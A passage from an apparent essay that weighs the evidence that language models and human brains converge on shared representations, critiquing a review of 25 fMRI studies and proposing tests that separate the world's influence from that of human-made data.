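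As evidence for this, Mineault cites a study that matched the representations of a vision model and a text model without using any images paired with their descriptions. He also notes that much follow-up work disputes whether the principle always holds.

If the hypothesis is true and extends to the brain, a language model might resemble a person because both have learned about dogs, kitchens and car chases, not because the model learned from people's writing. Similarity to the brain would then be weaker evidence that models learn human ways of thinking from human text. A capable system trained on video or sensor readings might show much of the same similarity.

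*Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025 to test the hypothesis that better models approach a representation that the brain shares. If so, larger models and models trained on more tasks should match the brain better. Several of the studies found that larger models did. But one compared trained models with untrained models of the same dimensions, and found that the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Results for instruction tuning, which covers many tasks, were mixed. The review nevertheless concludes that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

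That conclusion seems too generous, and the case that brains and current AI systems naturally converge is weak for now. Of the 25 studies, 22 used encoding models, which can rescale distances, but the hypothesis is about the distances themselves. The Pythia models also kept getting better at predicting words long after their match with the language network had stopped rising. Researchers still disagree about how to compare representations and how to interpret correlations with brain recordings.

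It is also hard to separate the world's influence on a model from the influence of the people who record it. Writers choose which distinctions to put into words and photographers choose what to photograph, so a vision model and a language model could agree partly because both learned from records that people made. A better test would check whether a system trained on data that people had little part in selecting still predicts brain responses to sentences.

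Some evidence already suggests that the particular text a language model learns from affects the match. LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B learned from descriptions of the same world, but each matched brain responses best in its main training language. This is compatible with convergence if the models hadn't learned their weaker languages well enough. In that case, the gap between languages should close as models become fluent in all of them, which researchers could test with the same recordings and newer open models.
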